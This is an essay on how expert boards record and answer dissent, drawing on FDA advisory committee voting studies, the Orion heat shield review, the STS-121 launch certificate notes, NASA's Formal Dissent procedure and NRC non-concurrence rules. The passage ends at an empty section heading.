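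In 2007, the FDA adopted a compromise between secret and public voting for its advisory committees. Until then, the chair called on members one at a time to state and explain their votes aloud, so everyone except the first voter had heard at least one other answer before voting. From 1 August 2007, members voted simultaneously by pressing electronic buttons, then revealed and explained their votes after the chair had announced the totals. In *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, the sociologists Urfalino and Costa (2015) named the arrangement for its two stages, the secret vote and the public explanation.

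The FDA could have kept the votes secret permanently. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) place the reform in the context of a controversy over conflicts of interest. The reasons they discuss for open voting include the strong suspicion that experts colluded with drug companies, and the committees' role in informing the public. A secret ballot would have made that suspicion harder to answer. The compromise keeps members from following one another's votes but gives them little protection against reprisal, because sponsors and employers learn how each member voted a few minutes later. An organisation whose staff fear their managers would need a more private ballot than the FDA's.

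### What changed when the FDA's experts voted together

The FDA made the change because it worried that later voters were copying earlier ones. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimated how often this had happened. An earlier version of the study, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018), used more than ten thousand votes from before and after the change.

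Nobody can observe a panellist's private opinion, so the two economists modelled it. In the model, described in a poster for *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, each member privately assesses the drug and votes yes if the assessment clears a threshold, which is higher for more cautious people. An "expressive" member uses only that assessment. A "herd" member also considers the votes already cast, so a run of yes votes can turn a private no into a public yes. Simultaneous votes show how panels behave when nobody has a vote to follow, and comparing them with sequential votes lets the economists estimate how many members are of the herd type.

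Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, 9 per cent of sequential votes did go against the voter's own assessment. The second figure is much lower because willing panellists had no reason to switch when earlier voters were divided or agreed with them. On a committee of twelve, 9 per cent is still about one vote per question, which is enough to turn an 11–1 result into a unanimous one.

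*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 1,091 voting questions and found that the share answered unanimously fell from about 45 per cent before the switch to 26 per cent after it. The estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent, after adjustment for changes in the products, questions and membership.

The paper disputes that herding was the main cause. Members knew in advance how they would vote. Under the old procedure, a member could stay quiet in the discussion and still learn the others' views as they voted. Under the new one, anyone who wanted to know those views had to ask before voting. The share of questions that members directed to one another rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent, and quieter members did relatively more of the talking. To measure how widely each discussion ranged, the researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together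 and calculated how far the words in each transcript spread out. This measure rose after the switch and accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. The rest of the fall was too small to distinguish statistically from zero, which doesn't rule out some herding.

If the discussions themselves changed in 2007, a model that compares votes before and after the switch may count some of the effect of better discussion as herding. The rival explanation is also uncertain, because a committee that disagrees for other reasons will probably argue about more things, so wide discussion may partly be a result of disagreement. Every committee in the analysis switched on the same day, so there was no group that kept the old procedure for comparison, and anything else that changed at the FDA around 2007 could have contributed to the difference in votes.

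The researchers also checked what happened to the drugs, because less unanimity is not an improvement in itself. Under sequential voting, 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6 per cent) that the committees recommended and the FDA approved were later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4 per cent) under simultaneous voting. The share that received a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become stricter. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. Three or four fewer withdrawals under sequential voting would have closed the gap in withdrawal rates, and the drugs approved under simultaneous voting were newer, so there had been less time for problems to emerge.

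The case for simultaneous voting doesn't rest on this evidence alone, because the method has few drawbacks. The main one is that members can no longer learn from the reasons earlier voters give, so the board has to hear those reasons before it votes. Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*, reported that in February 2024 FDA officials defended committee votes as a source of clarity. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* also recommended keeping the votes, and asked the agency to say when committees should vote and to end sequential voting.

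### Speaking order and the chair

Simultaneous voting does not change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member voted against the majority. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to vote in the minority under both sequential and simultaneous voting.

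The result seems odd because people who follow others should end up in the majority. One possible explanation is that the first speakers win over enough undecided colleagues to form a majority, so they are seldom outvoted. The study also excluded unanimous votes, so it would have missed any cases in which late speakers dropped their objections and made the vote unanimous. Under either explanation, a chair who always starts at the same end of the table gives some members more influence than others. Drawing lots for the speaking order is a simple remedy. Another is to start with the most junior member, though this puts pressure on the least experienced person.

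The chair's opinion matters more than anyone else's, particularly where the chair is also the decision authority, as on NASA's senior councils. A member who speaks after such a chair is commenting on what sounds like a decision the chair has already made. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position after Jerry Mason opened the caucus.

A chair may need to speak early because the others lack facts that the chair knows, or because there are only ten minutes to stop something dangerous. If the chair withholds a view, members may also try to guess it from the tone of the chair's questions. The chair can usually circulate the facts with the agenda and hold back a verdict until everyone has handed in a written judgement.

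### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

If a board's members still all agree, some chairs appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the proposal whatever they think of it. Nemeth argued in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger frees the others to think, even when the challenger is wrong. She doubted that a role-player could do the same, because nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

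She and her colleagues tested this in an experiment she described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments supposedly from three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. When the third argued for a high award, the participant was told either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these, separating the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

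Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, reported that in an earlier comparison with a sincere dissenter, the devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to find more support for the view they already held. Their new experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's private view. This time the researchers also judged the number and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions of the advocate.

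The arguments in the compensation experiment were the same, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them. This result covers only a small part of the problem. The participants were not making a launch decision and had no careers at stake, and the researchers measured thoughts and solutions, not whether a group avoided a disaster. A sincere dissenter on a real board would probably also know things that a role-player doesn't.

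The experiments compare a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, but a chair who has no sincere dissenter can only choose between an advocate and no opposition. An advocate with a week and access to the raw data might still find a typing error that everyone else missed. But the file will contain objections that nobody held, and later readers may believe that the board tested the decision against real opposition, so the record should say that the role was assigned. Before assigning an advocate, the chair should look for a real opponent, outside the board if necessary.

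### The Orion heat shield

NASA faced this last choice over Orion, its capsule for carrying astronauts to the Moon and back. In 2022 an uncrewed Orion returned from the Artemis I mission with more than 100 places where its heat shield had chipped away unexpectedly, according to an Inspector General's report covered by SpaceNews. The shield is covered with blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly. NASA's investigators concluded that the blocks were not permeable enough to let gas escape. During the "skip", when Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose and then descended again, gas had built up inside the Avcoat and broken pieces off.

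NASA had already fitted the shield for the next flight, Artemis II, which would carry four people. Wattles reported for CNN, in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*, that about 6 per cent of the first shield had been permeable, and that this part had not cracked. The second shield had no permeable areas.

In April 2024 NASA set up an independent team, chaired by Paul Hill, to review the investigation into Orion's heat shield (*Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion’s Heat Shield*). The review lasted three months, according to NASA. AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024) reported that the team unanimously agreed with the investigators about the root cause. In December 2024 NASA announced that it would fly the shield as built and change the re-entry path.

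A reader could easily mistake this for unanimous approval of the flight by the independent experts. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the team, told Wattles that until January 2026, more than a year later, he had serious doubts about putting a crew on Artemis II. Experts can agree on why one shield cracked and still disagree about whether to fly another, so a report of unanimity means little without the exact question the members answered.

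Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher who publicly opposed the flight, gives a more troubling account of the team in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026). He alleges that the team's leader told members early on that they would all have to agree with the report and that there would be no dissenting opinions. He also says that one member first declared that he would not fly on Artemis II and later changed his mind, which Camarda attributes to a flood of information from the programme and too little access to other analyses. Camarda was not on the team, gives no source for either claim, and was already a fierce critic of the programme.

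Suppose a member dropped his objection and signed a report that had to be unanimous. He may have studied the laboratory tests and found that they answered his worry, or he may have grown tired of being the last to hold out. His signature would look the same either way, so to tell persuasion from pressure, a reader would need his first judgement with its reasons, the evidence he saw afterwards and his own explanation of the change. If he had worried about how cracks grow and the new evidence concerned only how they start, the explanation would need a closer look. A secret ballot at the end would also help, since he might write on it something he would not tell the chair.

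Outsiders cannot look for any of this in the report, because NASA, according to Camarda, redacted almost all of the team's final version. In *What bad news is NASA hiding about the heat shield*, Zimmerman described a heat shield report completed in August 2024 that NASA released with every page blacked out. He concluded that the agency was hiding something alarming, but the redactions don't establish that. Camarda says the technical documents he saw were subject to export controls, which would explain why NASA withheld some of the content. Export controls would hardly explain withholding a simple statement of whether any member had reservations.

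The critics had a serious technical case. NASA's investigators had used a program called the Crack Indication Tool to estimate when Avcoat would start to crack. Camarda objected that it could not predict crack growth, the process that made large pieces break away. It was also calibrated to flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, while the shield is a curved dish 16.5 feet wide. He read a NASA chart as showing that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first burst of heating on Artemis I, so he expected a change to the skip to prevent little of the damage. He also says managers dismissed a dissenting opinion that engineers had filed years before, when NASA dropped the honeycomb structure that had held the Avcoat on an earlier test flight.

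Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that Ed Pope, a heat shield specialist outside NASA, put the chance of the shield failing at between one in five and one in 50. Dan Rasky, who had worked on thermal protection at NASA for more than 30 years, also opposed flying a crew.

Olivas accepted that the tool could not predict crack growth, but he trusted it because its results matched laboratory tests and it had correctly reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, added that the structure beneath the Avcoat had briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests. Even so, he told Wattles that the risk was moderate, not low.

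On 8 January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a three-hour meeting that he said was meant to gauge dissenting opinions. Olivas and Camarda both attended. Olivas said the investigators' presentation had resolved his doubts, but Camarda says Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that NASA did not let him present his case. Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* that Camarda denied a press account suggesting the meeting had eased his concerns.

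Both men may be describing the meeting accurately. A good presentation can answer one person's question even when the agenda allows no time for another's. But if the decision was already final, the meeting could explain it to dissenters but came too late for their views to affect it. NASA officials later described the mission managers' decision to launch as unanimous.

Artemis II launched on 1 April and landed safely on 10 April. After its first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I, in line with the ground tests. It planned to take samples and X-ray the shield over the summer. The reduced loss counts against Camarda's prediction that a new flight path would make little difference.

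The crew's survival is much weaker evidence. Camarda had thought they would probably return safely, and Pope's figures gave them an 80 to 98 per cent chance of avoiding a shield failure. Even if the shield was practically certain to hold on NASA's view, a safe return was at most about 1.25 times as likely on that view as on Pope's most pessimistic figure. Whether the managers decided well depends on what they knew on 1 April and how carefully they had tested it. Camarda feared that a safe flight would convince them that their way of making decisions was sound, and Olivas, who supported the flight, shared his concern about mistaking luck for skill.

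NASA could learn more about its reviewers' judgement from the condition of the recovered heat shield than from the landing. Reviewers who wrote down before launch how much Avcoat they expected to break away, and when, can compare their forecasts with the samples and X-rays, but those who only voted to fly have no forecast to check.

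## Writing the dissent into the decision

First judgements help later readers only if someone puts them in the decision file. In June 2006, two of NASA's most senior officials wrote their disagreement by hand on the decision document itself.

Senior NASA managers approved a shuttle launch by signing a Certificate of Flight Readiness under the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". The certificate for STS-121 covered a flight of Discovery, the second shuttle mission since the loss of Columbia. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, crossed those words out, as Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*.

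Scolese replaced the printed words with "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". He added that he would not appeal against this launch, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station. O'Connor struck out the printed concurrence and wrote that he was also "no go", because the "ice frost ramps" could cause the loss of the vehicle. He added that he did not intend to contest the Administrator's acceptance of the risk, and that he concurred with proceeding.

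### The foam on Discovery's tank

The ice-frost ramps were foam coverings on 37 metal brackets, which held pipes and a cable tray to the outside of the shuttle's fuel tank. The foam kept ice from forming on the brackets before launch. On the previous flight, in July 2005, a one-pound piece had broken off a different foam structure, a wind deflector. NASA removed the deflectors, which left the ice-frost ramps as the most worrying foam on the tank. Engineers had learned that cracks could form where thick foam lay on top of other foam. They designed a replacement ramp, but it did worse than the original in a wind tunnel, so managers kept the original for the next few flights.

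The heaviest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds (41 grams). Harwood (2006) reports in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, based on computer models. The piece that doomed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds, but a much smaller one could also do catastrophic damage if it came off from the worst place at the worst moment.

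NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning that over about 100 flights, foam from these ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage to a shuttle. NASA planned only about 17 more flights, but the rating did not change, and no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, said the rating meant he could not accept the risk on his own and had to send the question to the agency's leaders.

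The Administrator, Michael Griffin, disputed the word "probable". In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), he pointed out that shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps and that the ramps had not caused either of the two losses. That record was compatible with the engineers' rating. If "probable" meant an even chance of losing a shuttle to the ramps in 100 flights, the risk on each flight would be about 0.7 per cent, and NASA would have had a 45 per cent chance of flying 114 times without such a loss. But the same risk comes to only about 11 per cent over 17 flights, so Griffin could also reasonably deny that a loss was probable before the shuttle retired. Hale said the argument over definitions had gone on for about six weeks.

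Griffin chose to launch mainly because he didn't think he was risking the crew. Foam from the tank would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. The astronauts could then inspect the damage, try to repair it or wait in the station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected to need six or seven weeks to launch the shuttle Atlantis to fetch them. O'Connor agreed with this reasoning, but he acknowledged that Atlantis would have the same ramps, so whatever had damaged Discovery could damage it too.

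Griffin also feared that a delay would squeeze too many flights into the shuttle's last year, because it was due to retire in 2010. He was willing to risk a vehicle, and he said he would move to end the programme if NASA lost another one. His schedule argument is reasonable, but it would support almost any launch as long as nobody questioned the 2010 deadline. He and his managers also doubted that a hasty redesign would be safer, and they wanted new cameras on the flight to show how the foam behaved. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

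### What a vote count would have hidden

Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the members of the review board. All except O'Connor and Scolese were "go". Someone who later read only the vote count would know that two members had opposed the launch, but not that both considered the crew safe enough or that neither wanted to stop the flight.

In the notes, Scolese and O'Connor also give different reasons for not appealing. Scolese relied on the station, so his acceptance would not extend to a shuttle that could not reach it, such as one sent to repair the Hubble telescope. O'Connor relied on Administrator Griffin's decision. He told reporters that a dissent would normally go to a further review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended this review himself and had already accepted the risk. An appeal would therefore have gone back to Griffin.

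Some of the votes in favour had conditions too. The office in charge of the tank supported the launch on the understanding that NASA would redesign the ramps as soon as it could. Gerstenmaier said at the press conference that members who were "go" differed about what that meant. If they signed under the printed words without adding anything, they all look equally satisfied on the certificate.

Gerstenmaier said NASA gave O'Connor and Scolese the freedom to write what they liked. They also ran their own offices, and Griffin called them long-standing friends. A junior engineer might hesitate to cross out a line on an official certificate, but would need less nerve to fill in a blank space headed "reservations".

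Even these notes leave out a lot. O'Connor told reporters that he thought the ramps were "just barely into the unacceptable risk area" and that people had grown less worried as the models improved. He had voted no partly so that the agency's highest level would make the decision. Someone who read only his note might think he was as alarmed as Roger Boisjoly had been about Challenger's seals.

Harwood asked Griffin how he would explain to an outsider that two officials could recommend against a flight and still be content for it to go ahead. Griffin replied that if NASA could launch only when everyone agreed, it would not need an Administrator. He had heard the objections and overruled them. The notes did not give their authors a veto, so he could launch without persuading them to withdraw their objections.

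### NASA's Formal Dissent procedure

The following year NASA taught its managers the written procedure that it now calls Formal Dissent. The disagreement must be "substantive", important enough for a higher manager to decide, and about a decision that the objector judges not to be in NASA's best interest. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, said that a dissent "is a big deal!" and listed remarks that do not qualify: "The other alternative is better" and "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it".

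The procedure has five steps:

1. The objector specifically asks for the dissent to be recorded and resolved through the procedure.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their own positions, reasons and recommendations. The 2007 slides call for a joint memo, which a representative of each view approves. In an emergency they can make the case orally.
3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management. The level above that is also told about it.
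4. The manager decides, and the written decision goes to the objector and into the project's record.
5. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level, and from there as far as the Administrator.

The project's manager may go ahead "at risk" while the dispute continues, provided the next level knows. This keeps a dissent from becoming a veto, but if the objector wins after the launch, it is too late to stop it.

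Writing the joint memo may settle some disputes by itself. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* says other programmes found that putting an issue in writing made it less personal and often led the two sides to agree before it went any higher. NASA did not name those programmes or give figures, but the claim is plausible, because people who have to list the facts they agree on may discover that they were arguing about different things.

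Objectors can get help from NASA's technical authorities, who are senior specialists independent of the projects they oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority with control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any exemptions from them. NASA extended the idea to all its spaceflight programmes and created authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

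According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a project does not pay its technical authority's salary, and an engineering authority's own department signs the performance appraisal. The engineers who do the project's daily work are paid from its budget, so they can't hold the role. If a project wants to be excused from one of the authority's requirements, the authority's decision is binding unless the project appeals. On other questions, the authority is one adviser among several and has to file a dissent to contest the result, like anyone else.

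Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, told engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that technical authorities should look for people who disagree with a decision, which helps with the problem that nobody asks for objections. The authorities should then try to resolve the disagreement without a formal dissent. If that fails, they should guide the objector through the formal procedure and make sure someone documents the outcome. A technical authority who mediates well may therefore improve a decision without leaving any record of the objection.

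NASA dropped the name "Dissenting Opinion" in 2020 because it implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. In the memorandum announcing the change, NASA (2020) also told each centre to keep a list of the formal dissents raised there, with their status and the highest level they had reached. Agency leaders had rejected a proposal to let the centres settle dissents themselves, because it would have prevented dissents from reaching the Administrator. Instead, a centre's director can send an urgent dissent straight to headquarters.

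The insistence on data could discourage some of the objections that NASA most needs to hear. Boisjoly had no more data on cold seals, and Rodney Rocha needed photographs of Columbia's wing to get any data. NASA's 2007 slides cited both accidents as reasons for the procedure. A sensible manager would accept "we have never tested this below 53°F" as a fact and a sound basis for dissent, but a manager who wanted to dismiss it could call it vague.

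The independence of the engineering authority has also become harder to judge. In May 2026, NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, was now also its chief engineer, and said this would protect the "autonomy" of engineering decisions. An engineer who disagreed with the chief engineer could previously appeal to the associate administrator before going to the Administrator, but the chief engineer and associate administrator are now the same person. However, the directorates that run NASA's missions now report directly to the Administrator, so Kshatriya is not in their immediate line of command.

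A procedure also depends on managers who are willing to listen. NASA had been teaching the procedure for 17 years by the time of the troubled Starliner flight in 2024. The report on that flight still described a climate in which people ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

### Doubts below the threshold

Formal Dissent would probably not have required the notes on Discovery's certificate. Scolese disagreed with the launch but could live with it, and NASA's slides exclude that position from the definition of dissent in almost the same words. O'Connor signed after the Administrator had already decided. If both men had supported the decision without asking for a formal record, as the procedure allows, the file might have contained no dissent from either.

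NASA has good reasons for a high threshold. A formal dissent takes up the time of at least two levels of management, and a project that sent every preference to headquarters would struggle to finish. But under the procedure, people who want their disagreement on the record must also ask a higher manager to rule on it, and many may want only the record. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their disagreement on the certificate without asking for a ruling.

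Training can narrow the options. The 2023 Goddard slides show only two choices: "agree", for people willing to support the decision, and "disagree", for those who are not. Someone who disagrees but will support the decision appears to belong under "agree". Hyde and colleagues leave informal dissent to the individual project and note that the agency does not define it.

Strong objections can go unfiled as well. Hyde and colleagues use the term "churn" for an argument that keeps distracting a project. They think it most often occurs when managers have accepted a technical risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a formal dissent. The slides give no count, so this is the judgement of three experienced engineers. They treat churn as a reason to file a dissent and settle the matter. It is also a reason not to assume that engineers are satisfied when none of them has filed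 a formal dissent.

Mild doubts matter most when they recur. Suppose ten reviewers approve a seal before each of six flights, and each time three of them think its safety margin is slightly too thin but accept it. The six files hold 60 signatures and no dissent. A manager who read them before the seventh flight would see no sign that anyone had questioned the seal, although 18 of the signatures came with the same reservation. One line from each doubter would have exposed the pattern without delaying any of the flights. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings and falling foam in much the same way, one flight at a time.

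### Minutes that nobody has to ask for

American research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, work under a rule that has no such threshold and doesn't depend on a member's request. The federal regulation 45 CFR 46.115 requires their minutes to show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. If the board demands changes to a study or rejects it, the minutes must give the basis. They must also contain "a written summary of the discussion of controverted issues and their resolution".

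The duty to summarise disputes preserves more information than the duty to count votes. If the rule had applied to the private caucus before Challenger's launch, the count would have been four to nil, since only the four executives decided. But the minutes would also have had to mention that two engineers, who had no vote, argued against launching. The duty also covers objections that the group resolved. If a member of an ethics board thinks a study takes too much blood from children, and the researchers agree to halve the amount, a later board can find out why the limit is there.

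The rule leaves the secretary to decide what was controversial, and the secretary may reduce a careful argument to "members discussed blood volume". The regulation doesn't require the minutes to name the people who voted no, or require the objector to approve the summary. The secretary also can't summarise a doubt that nobody voiced. The rule works best together with written judgements collected before the meeting, which show the secretary which issues are in dispute.

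A board can combine the two systems by recording every substantive objection automatically, as an ethics board does, and letting objectors choose whether to escalate theirs, as NASA does. Objectors should write or approve the wording themselves.

### What to write down

O'Connor's note took up a few lines beside his signature. It left out some details that he and Griffin gave to reporters, which would have helped a later reader.

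| Field | On the certificate | Explained only to reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim disputed | That the risk of losing the vehicle to the ice-frost ramps was acceptable | Foam might make a hole that the crew could not repair |
| Evidence | None | Cracks under the foam, and models of the debris |
| Confidence | None | A close call, "just barely" unacceptable |
| What would change his mind | None | Nothing definite, though better models had reduced the concern |
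| Reply | The Administrator accepted the risk | Griffin's reasons: the flight record, the station as a refuge, the schedule |
| First and final positions | "No go", but concurs with proceeding | He wanted the highest level to decide |
| Date | Signed by 17 June 2006 | Griffin had discussed the risk with the board the day before |

The claim should be a single sentence that could turn out to be true or false. "I object to Orion's heat shield" leaves unclear whether the objector disputes the cause of the cracking or the plan to fly again. "The new flight path will not prevent large pieces from breaking off" is a claim someone can check after landing.

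The evidence in a dissent should include what data are missing. An objector who writes "no test below 53°F" tells the decision authority something useful and makes it harder for a manager to reply that the objection has no data behind it.

To record confidence, the objector should estimate how likely the failure is and say how firm that estimate is. The record should also separate disagreement about how large a risk is from disagreement about whether to take it, since two people can agree on the risk and still disagree about taking it. O'Connor and Griffin disagreed partly about how dangerous the foam was, but Griffin was also weighing the flight schedule four years ahead, which he said O'Connor and Scolese were not paid to worry about. More tests could have narrowed only the disagreement about the foam.

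Asking what would change the objector's mind gives managers a way to settle the disagreement. Rocha could have answered "a clear photograph of the left wing". If the objector can't think of anything, the decision authority learns that further tests are unlikely to bring agreement. Managers may be tempted to order the easiest test that roughly fits the description, so objectors should be able to say whether the result answers their concern.

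The same record should include the reply, the name of the person who made it, the objector's first and final positions, and an explanation of any change between them. Each entry needs a date and, on a night like the one before Challenger's launch, a time.

A complete record can still be short. Here is an invented one, for a fuel valve:

> **Claim disputed:** Valve B will close at −20°C. **Evidence:** The valve passed twelve tests, but none was colder than −5°C. **Confidence:** I put the chance of a stuck valve at about 1 in 20, but it could be 1 in 100. **What would change my mind:** Five clean closures at −20°C. **First position, 3 March, 10:15:** We should not launch. **Reply, 4 March, 16:40, project manager:** We ran three tests at −20°C and the valve closed each time. There is no time for two more. **Final position, 4 March, 17:20:** I am still opposed, but I now put the risk at 1 in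 50 and will not appeal.

This takes a few minutes to write. If the valve sticks two years later, investigators will know what the manager knew. If it never sticks in 200 cold flights, they will know that the engineer's estimate of 1 in 50 was probably too high. In either case, they would have learned much less if the engineer had written only "no".

### Keeping the record

A dissent record should last at least as long as the decision can still do harm. Ethics boards must keep the records of a study for at least three years after it ends, which may be too short if a side effect takes ten years to appear. A spacecraft part may stay in use for decades, so any recorded objection to it should stay available until the last one is out of service.

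A board should add replies and changes of mind below the original entry and never overwrite it. A record that kept only Thiokol's latest recommendation on Challenger would have left out the earlier objection to launching. Objectors should get a copy of the record, and someone outside the project should keep another, because the manager whose decision is in dispute has the most obvious reason to get rid of it.

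Naming objectors in a dissent record, like holding an open ballot, makes it easier to get an explanation but exposes people to reprisal. O'Connor and Scolese had less to fear from reprisal than most of their staff. Names also let a later reader check whether a warning about a seal came from a seal specialist. Objectors who want a reply or an appeal need to identify themselves to somebody.

*The Voyager Declaration* (2025) is a letter that current and former NASA employees declared to be their Formal Dissent. They objected, among other things, to any change NASA made to the technical authorities for reasons other than safety. Some withheld their names because they feared retaliation. NASA's procedure requires the two sides to agree on the facts and present their case jointly, which is hard for an anonymous dissenter to do. Anonymous signatures can show that more people share an objection,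 but readers can't judge what those people know.

One compromise is to give the dissenter's name to a custodian outside the project, such as a technical authority or an inspector general, and to show other readers only the person's field and experience. The custodian can pass questions and answers between readers and the dissenter. This protects people fairly well in a department of 300. On a board of seven with one metallurgist, "an experienced metallurgist" identifies the person, and colleagues may recognise the argument anyway, so a small board that wants candid objections has to protect the people who sign them.

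Lawyers sometimes advise staff to write less, because a plaintiff or journalist may read the record. The fear is realistic. US law lets federal agencies withhold some advice that staff give before a decision, but NASA published even Rocha's unsent email. Companies may have to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit, and sending a copy to a lawyer does not normally make an engineer's objection confidential. Publicity can also make members more guarded in debate.

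Engineers can testify in court about what they told their managers even if the organisation kept no record of their objections, and the organisation will then have no written reply from the time to show. A written objection with no answer is damaging evidence, but one with a careful answer can show that managers understood the risk and had reasons for taking it. The organisation should decide in advance how long to keep these records and apply the same rule to all of them, since destroying them once a lawsuit is expected can bring separate penalties.

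The press published the wording of O'Connor's and Scolese's notes before Discovery flew. The publicity was awkward for NASA, and some people worried that the agency was repeating the mistakes that led to the loss of Columbia. Griffin, who had already explained his decision in public, launched anyway. If foam from a ramp had wrecked the shuttle, investigators would have quoted the notes against him, but they would also have had his reasons for launching.

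## Answering a dissent and allowing an appeal

NASA sends a dissent up the management chain until someone resolves it. Managers also make the final decision at the NRC, but when someone disputes a position the agency has already adopted, it normally asks a panel of specialists for advice first.

The agency's directives of 2020 and 2023 set out its two procedures, the non-concurrence and the differing professional opinion (DPO). In March 2026 the agency revised both procedures to make them much faster.

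### Objecting before a document goes out

An engineer who disagrees with a draft safety evaluation can file a non-concurrence once the draft is circulating for signature. The NRC's 2020 directive opens the procedure to the draft's author, anyone listed to sign it, and anyone assigned to write or review part of it. A specialist in another office who happens to read the draft needs a manager's permission to file one.

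The engineer normally has five business days to fill in a form with her reasons and a proposed alternative. Her supervisor reads it and may join the objection. A senior executive, normally one level above the official who will sign the document, then takes charge and either appoints a coordinator or acts as one. If the engineer has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator drafts a summary of the dispute, lets her correct it, and then drafts a reply.

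The package, including the objection, then goes back to everyone on the list, and anyone who has already signed may withdraw their signature. NASA's George Hardy did not have this chance before the Challenger launch.

Officials normally issue the document only after the executive has signed the completed form. An official who needs to issue it sooner must first consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which manages the procedure. The directive sets no time limit, and managers are not to hold the objector accountable for a delay.

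The reviewer is not very independent. An executive one level above the signatory probably also wants the document finished on time. When the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, signs a document, the reviewer is normally an office director who works for him. The engineer can't appeal the result, though she can file a DPO after the document comes out.

Managers also decide whether the public sees the form. The objector can ask them to consider releasing it, but if she hasn't requested a written evaluation, the form stays internal. If she drops the case midway, staff remove all mention of it from the document's signature page and keep the form internal.

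### A non-concurrence on reactor inspections

In February 2026 Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections. His paper, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), proposed cuts that, together with changes approved earlier, would reduce direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. It drew a non-concurrence for also proposing to raise or otherwise adjust the threshold at which inspectors call a problem "more than minor" and document it as a finding.

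King's staff had evidence for lighter inspection. Events that could have led to a serious accident had become about 60 per cent less frequent over 25 years. Since 2020, reactors had had roughly half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. The staff added that the new threshold would affect only how the NRC documents problems of very low safety significance, and that plant owners would still have to fix them.

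King mentioned the objection in two sentences, which referred the commissioners to a separate enclosure with the non-concurrence and the decision-maker's resolution. The 2020 directive required him to enclose the form but let him choose whether to mention it, so he did slightly more than he had to. The commissioners could read the whole argument before they voted. The NRC planned to publish the paper without that enclosure, so the public would learn that somebody had objected to the screening but not why.

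The objector may have objected only to the wording of the new criteria, or may have worried that inspectors who document fewer small problems will find it harder to spot a pattern in them. The second objection would be serious after Davis-Besse, where inspectors saw warning signs and missed their importance. Without the enclosure, an outsider can't tell which objection the staff answered, or how well.

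After the commissioners approved the changes in March, Chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release (NRC, 2026) that the changes would let the agency and the industry "focus on what matters most today". According to the NRC's memorandum, the commissioners also told the staff to assess the cumulative effects of this and other regulatory changes, with one assessment due in December 2028. Staff doing that assessment could test the objection against almost three years of inspections, if they are given the enclosure.

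### Disputing a position the agency has adopted

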